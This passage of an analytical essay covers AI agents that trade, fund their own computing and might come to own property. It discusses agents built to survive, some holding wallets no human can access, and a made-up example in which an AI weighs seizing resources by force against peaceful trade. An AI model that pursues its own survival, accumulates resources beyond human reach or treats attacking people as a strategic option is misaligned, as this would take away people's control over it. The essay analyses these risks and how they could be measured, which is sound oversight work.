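Token holders did poorly in part because a token's price depends on what the next buyer will pay, and a successful treasury doesn't guarantee that anyone will want the token. The method also has flaws, including that it counts any increase in a wallet's balance as a purchase, even if the tokens were a gift. But two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency, so they had little reason to make the industry look bad.

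These projects look more like control concentrating among a few people than like people losing control to machines. Most of the gains went to a small number of wallets, presumably belonging to people, and the AI may have served mainly as advertising.

Tests in which models clearly traded alone have also gone poorly. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season of Alpha Arena in 2025, in which the research lab gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts with no human intervention. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, but GPT-5 had $4,126 left. The six together turned $60,000 into $42,298.

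Betting produced similar results. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports on KellyBench, in which eight AI systems placed bets throughout a simulated Premier League season. The models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money.

All these models are old now, and newer ones earn large profits in the simulated vending business. But the newest still lost money in all 15 of the real businesses they ran in December 2026. Even very good traders would struggle to beat a market full of other good traders, and if every customer of a broker uses an equally capable agent, they can't all do better than average. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) notes that most people who trade individual stocks lose money or do worse than the market.

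### Agents that pay for their own computing

Some developers have built agents that must pay their own running costs. Sigil, the creator of the Automaton program, describes it as a "sovereign AI agent" that needs no human operator and stops existing if it cannot pay for its computer. Bankless explains that the program monitors its wallet balance, spends less when money runs low and shuts down at zero. It buys computing from a marketplace where no human has to open an account or approve a purchase.

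Bankless finds it somewhat concerning that the agents are designed to survive rather than to complete a task. The worry is fair, because if thousands of such agents ran at once, those best at getting money would remain, whether they did useful work or cheated people. This would happen even if nobody made wealth one of their goals.

Autonomys describes a different design, the Funding Agent. It runs inside a sealed part of a computer's processor, where it generated its own wallet keys, which no person can see. When its computing credits run low, it tops them up from the wallet.

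No person has the keys to the wallet, but the money in it comes from users. If they stop contributing, the agent runs out of money, so it is more like a charity that depends on donations than a business that can grow by itself.

There don't seem to be reliable figures on how many self-funding agents cover their costs. Each of the seven models in Bottleneck Labs' experiment used about $133 of computing a day and earned nothing. At that rate, an agent with $1,000 and no income would last about a week. Cheaper computing would help it survive, but would also help its competitors.

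### Whether AI systems should own what they earn

Under present US law, the money in a self-funding agent's wallet cannot belong to the agent. Idaho reinforced this in 2022 by denying AI legal personhood, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also have stopped AI systems from owning property. These laws limit who can formally own the money, but they don't settle who controls it. Even if a court ruled that the Funding Agent's wallet belongs to its developer or its contributors, they still wouldn't have the keys needed to access it.

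In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should instead let AI systems capable of pursuing their own goals make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits. They think that without these rights, the best strategy for both people and powerful AI systems would be to disable or destroy the other side first. Their argument does not depend on whether AI has feelings.

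Rights could make peaceful work more attractive to an AI system than fighting. In a made-up example, a system could seize resources worth 30 but would lose 12 in the fight, for a net gain of 18. Peaceful work is worth 4 a year to it, but only if it can keep what it earns. Without rights, it gains nothing by waiting, so attacking looks better. With rights, it would earn 20 in five years, more than the 18 from attacking, and could go on earning. People also have more reason to leave it running if it keeps its contracts with them. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations and countries already have such rights, and that trade gives them a reason not to fight.

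An AI system that owned property could also lose it in court, which would address the problem that software cannot pay damages. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* adds the economic argument that property and contract rights would lay the groundwork for much faster progress once AI workers are common.

The plan depends on trade with people staying valuable to AI. If the AI system in the example reinvests its earnings until it could win resources worth 100, and trade with people still brings in only 4 a year, peace would take 22 years to yield more than an attack. Compounding could thus undermine the peace that property rights were meant to create. It is also unclear who the owner would be when a million copies of one model are running. Salib discussed this problem and liability in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

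Davidson is more cautious. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he considers companies made up only of AI systems that can own property, make profits and lobby the government. He would want a human to be the ultimate owner unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. Human ownership seems the safer default, since a government can grant property rights later much more easily than it can take them back from a wealthy owner.

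Even if competition between copies keeps AI wages close to the cost of computing, as Davidson expects, a small margin could add up. A copy that earned $1.05 an hour and spent $1.00 of it on computing would save $438 a year, and a million copies would save $438 million. One commenter objected that Davidson's reasoning would also show that monkeys have nothing to fear from people, because people will multiply until they are poor. Davidson replied that the human economy doesn't serve monkeys, whereas an AI economy would serve people if people had all the money to spend.

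Taxes would also slow accumulation. With a 10% return, a 50% tax on gains cuts the after-tax return to 5%, and the agents' share of wealth takes 230 years instead of 66 to grow from 0.1% to 10%. With a 30% return, the tax would have to take 90% of gains to hold that share constant.

Such a tax could be hard to collect. The same commenter argued that machines would have many ways to blur the line between consumption, trade, employment and investment. For example, an AI company could call a new data centre a business expense even if it mainly served the AI's own aims. Davidson thought this would be a problem even if AI systems earned no wages.

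### What to measure

The withdrawal rate is the share of agent-managed capital that owners take out each year. It is most informative after a bad year or a known fault, when attentive owners have a reason to act. A low rate in good times may only mean that owners are saving for retirement.

Depositors with a right to withdraw may also be unable to use it if they all try at once. The vaults that ASPERN tracks held $11.84 billion, of which only $2.03 billion, or 17%, was not lent out. If most depositors wanted their money on the same day, many would have to wait for borrowers to repay or for a buyer to take over the loans.

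Payouts to people should include only money that reaches someone who can spend it, not transfers between agents' funds. Researchers should also record who receives the payouts. If a fund pays its owners 1% a year and its provider 4%, the agents' share of wealth grows no faster than if the owners received all 5%, but the provider gets most of the money.

The share of capital that no person can reach is the hardest to measure. ASPERN has checked who controls 502 vaults. In 105 of them, holding $1.80 billion, whoever holds a single key has control, and no guardian can restrain them. That is closer to the opposite problem, because one person may have too much control. ASPERN has not checked the other 3,382 vaults, which hold $447.8 million.

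An auditor could test whether people can reach a fund's money by asking its owner to withdraw a small random amount within a day. If the owner can't, the auditor could ask whether a broker, stablecoin issuer or court could do it instead, and how long that would take. Money that none of them can withdraw deserves attention even if the sum is small. At 10% a year, $1 million would become about $13.8 billion in a century, although Thellusson's heirs received far less than such calculations had predicted.
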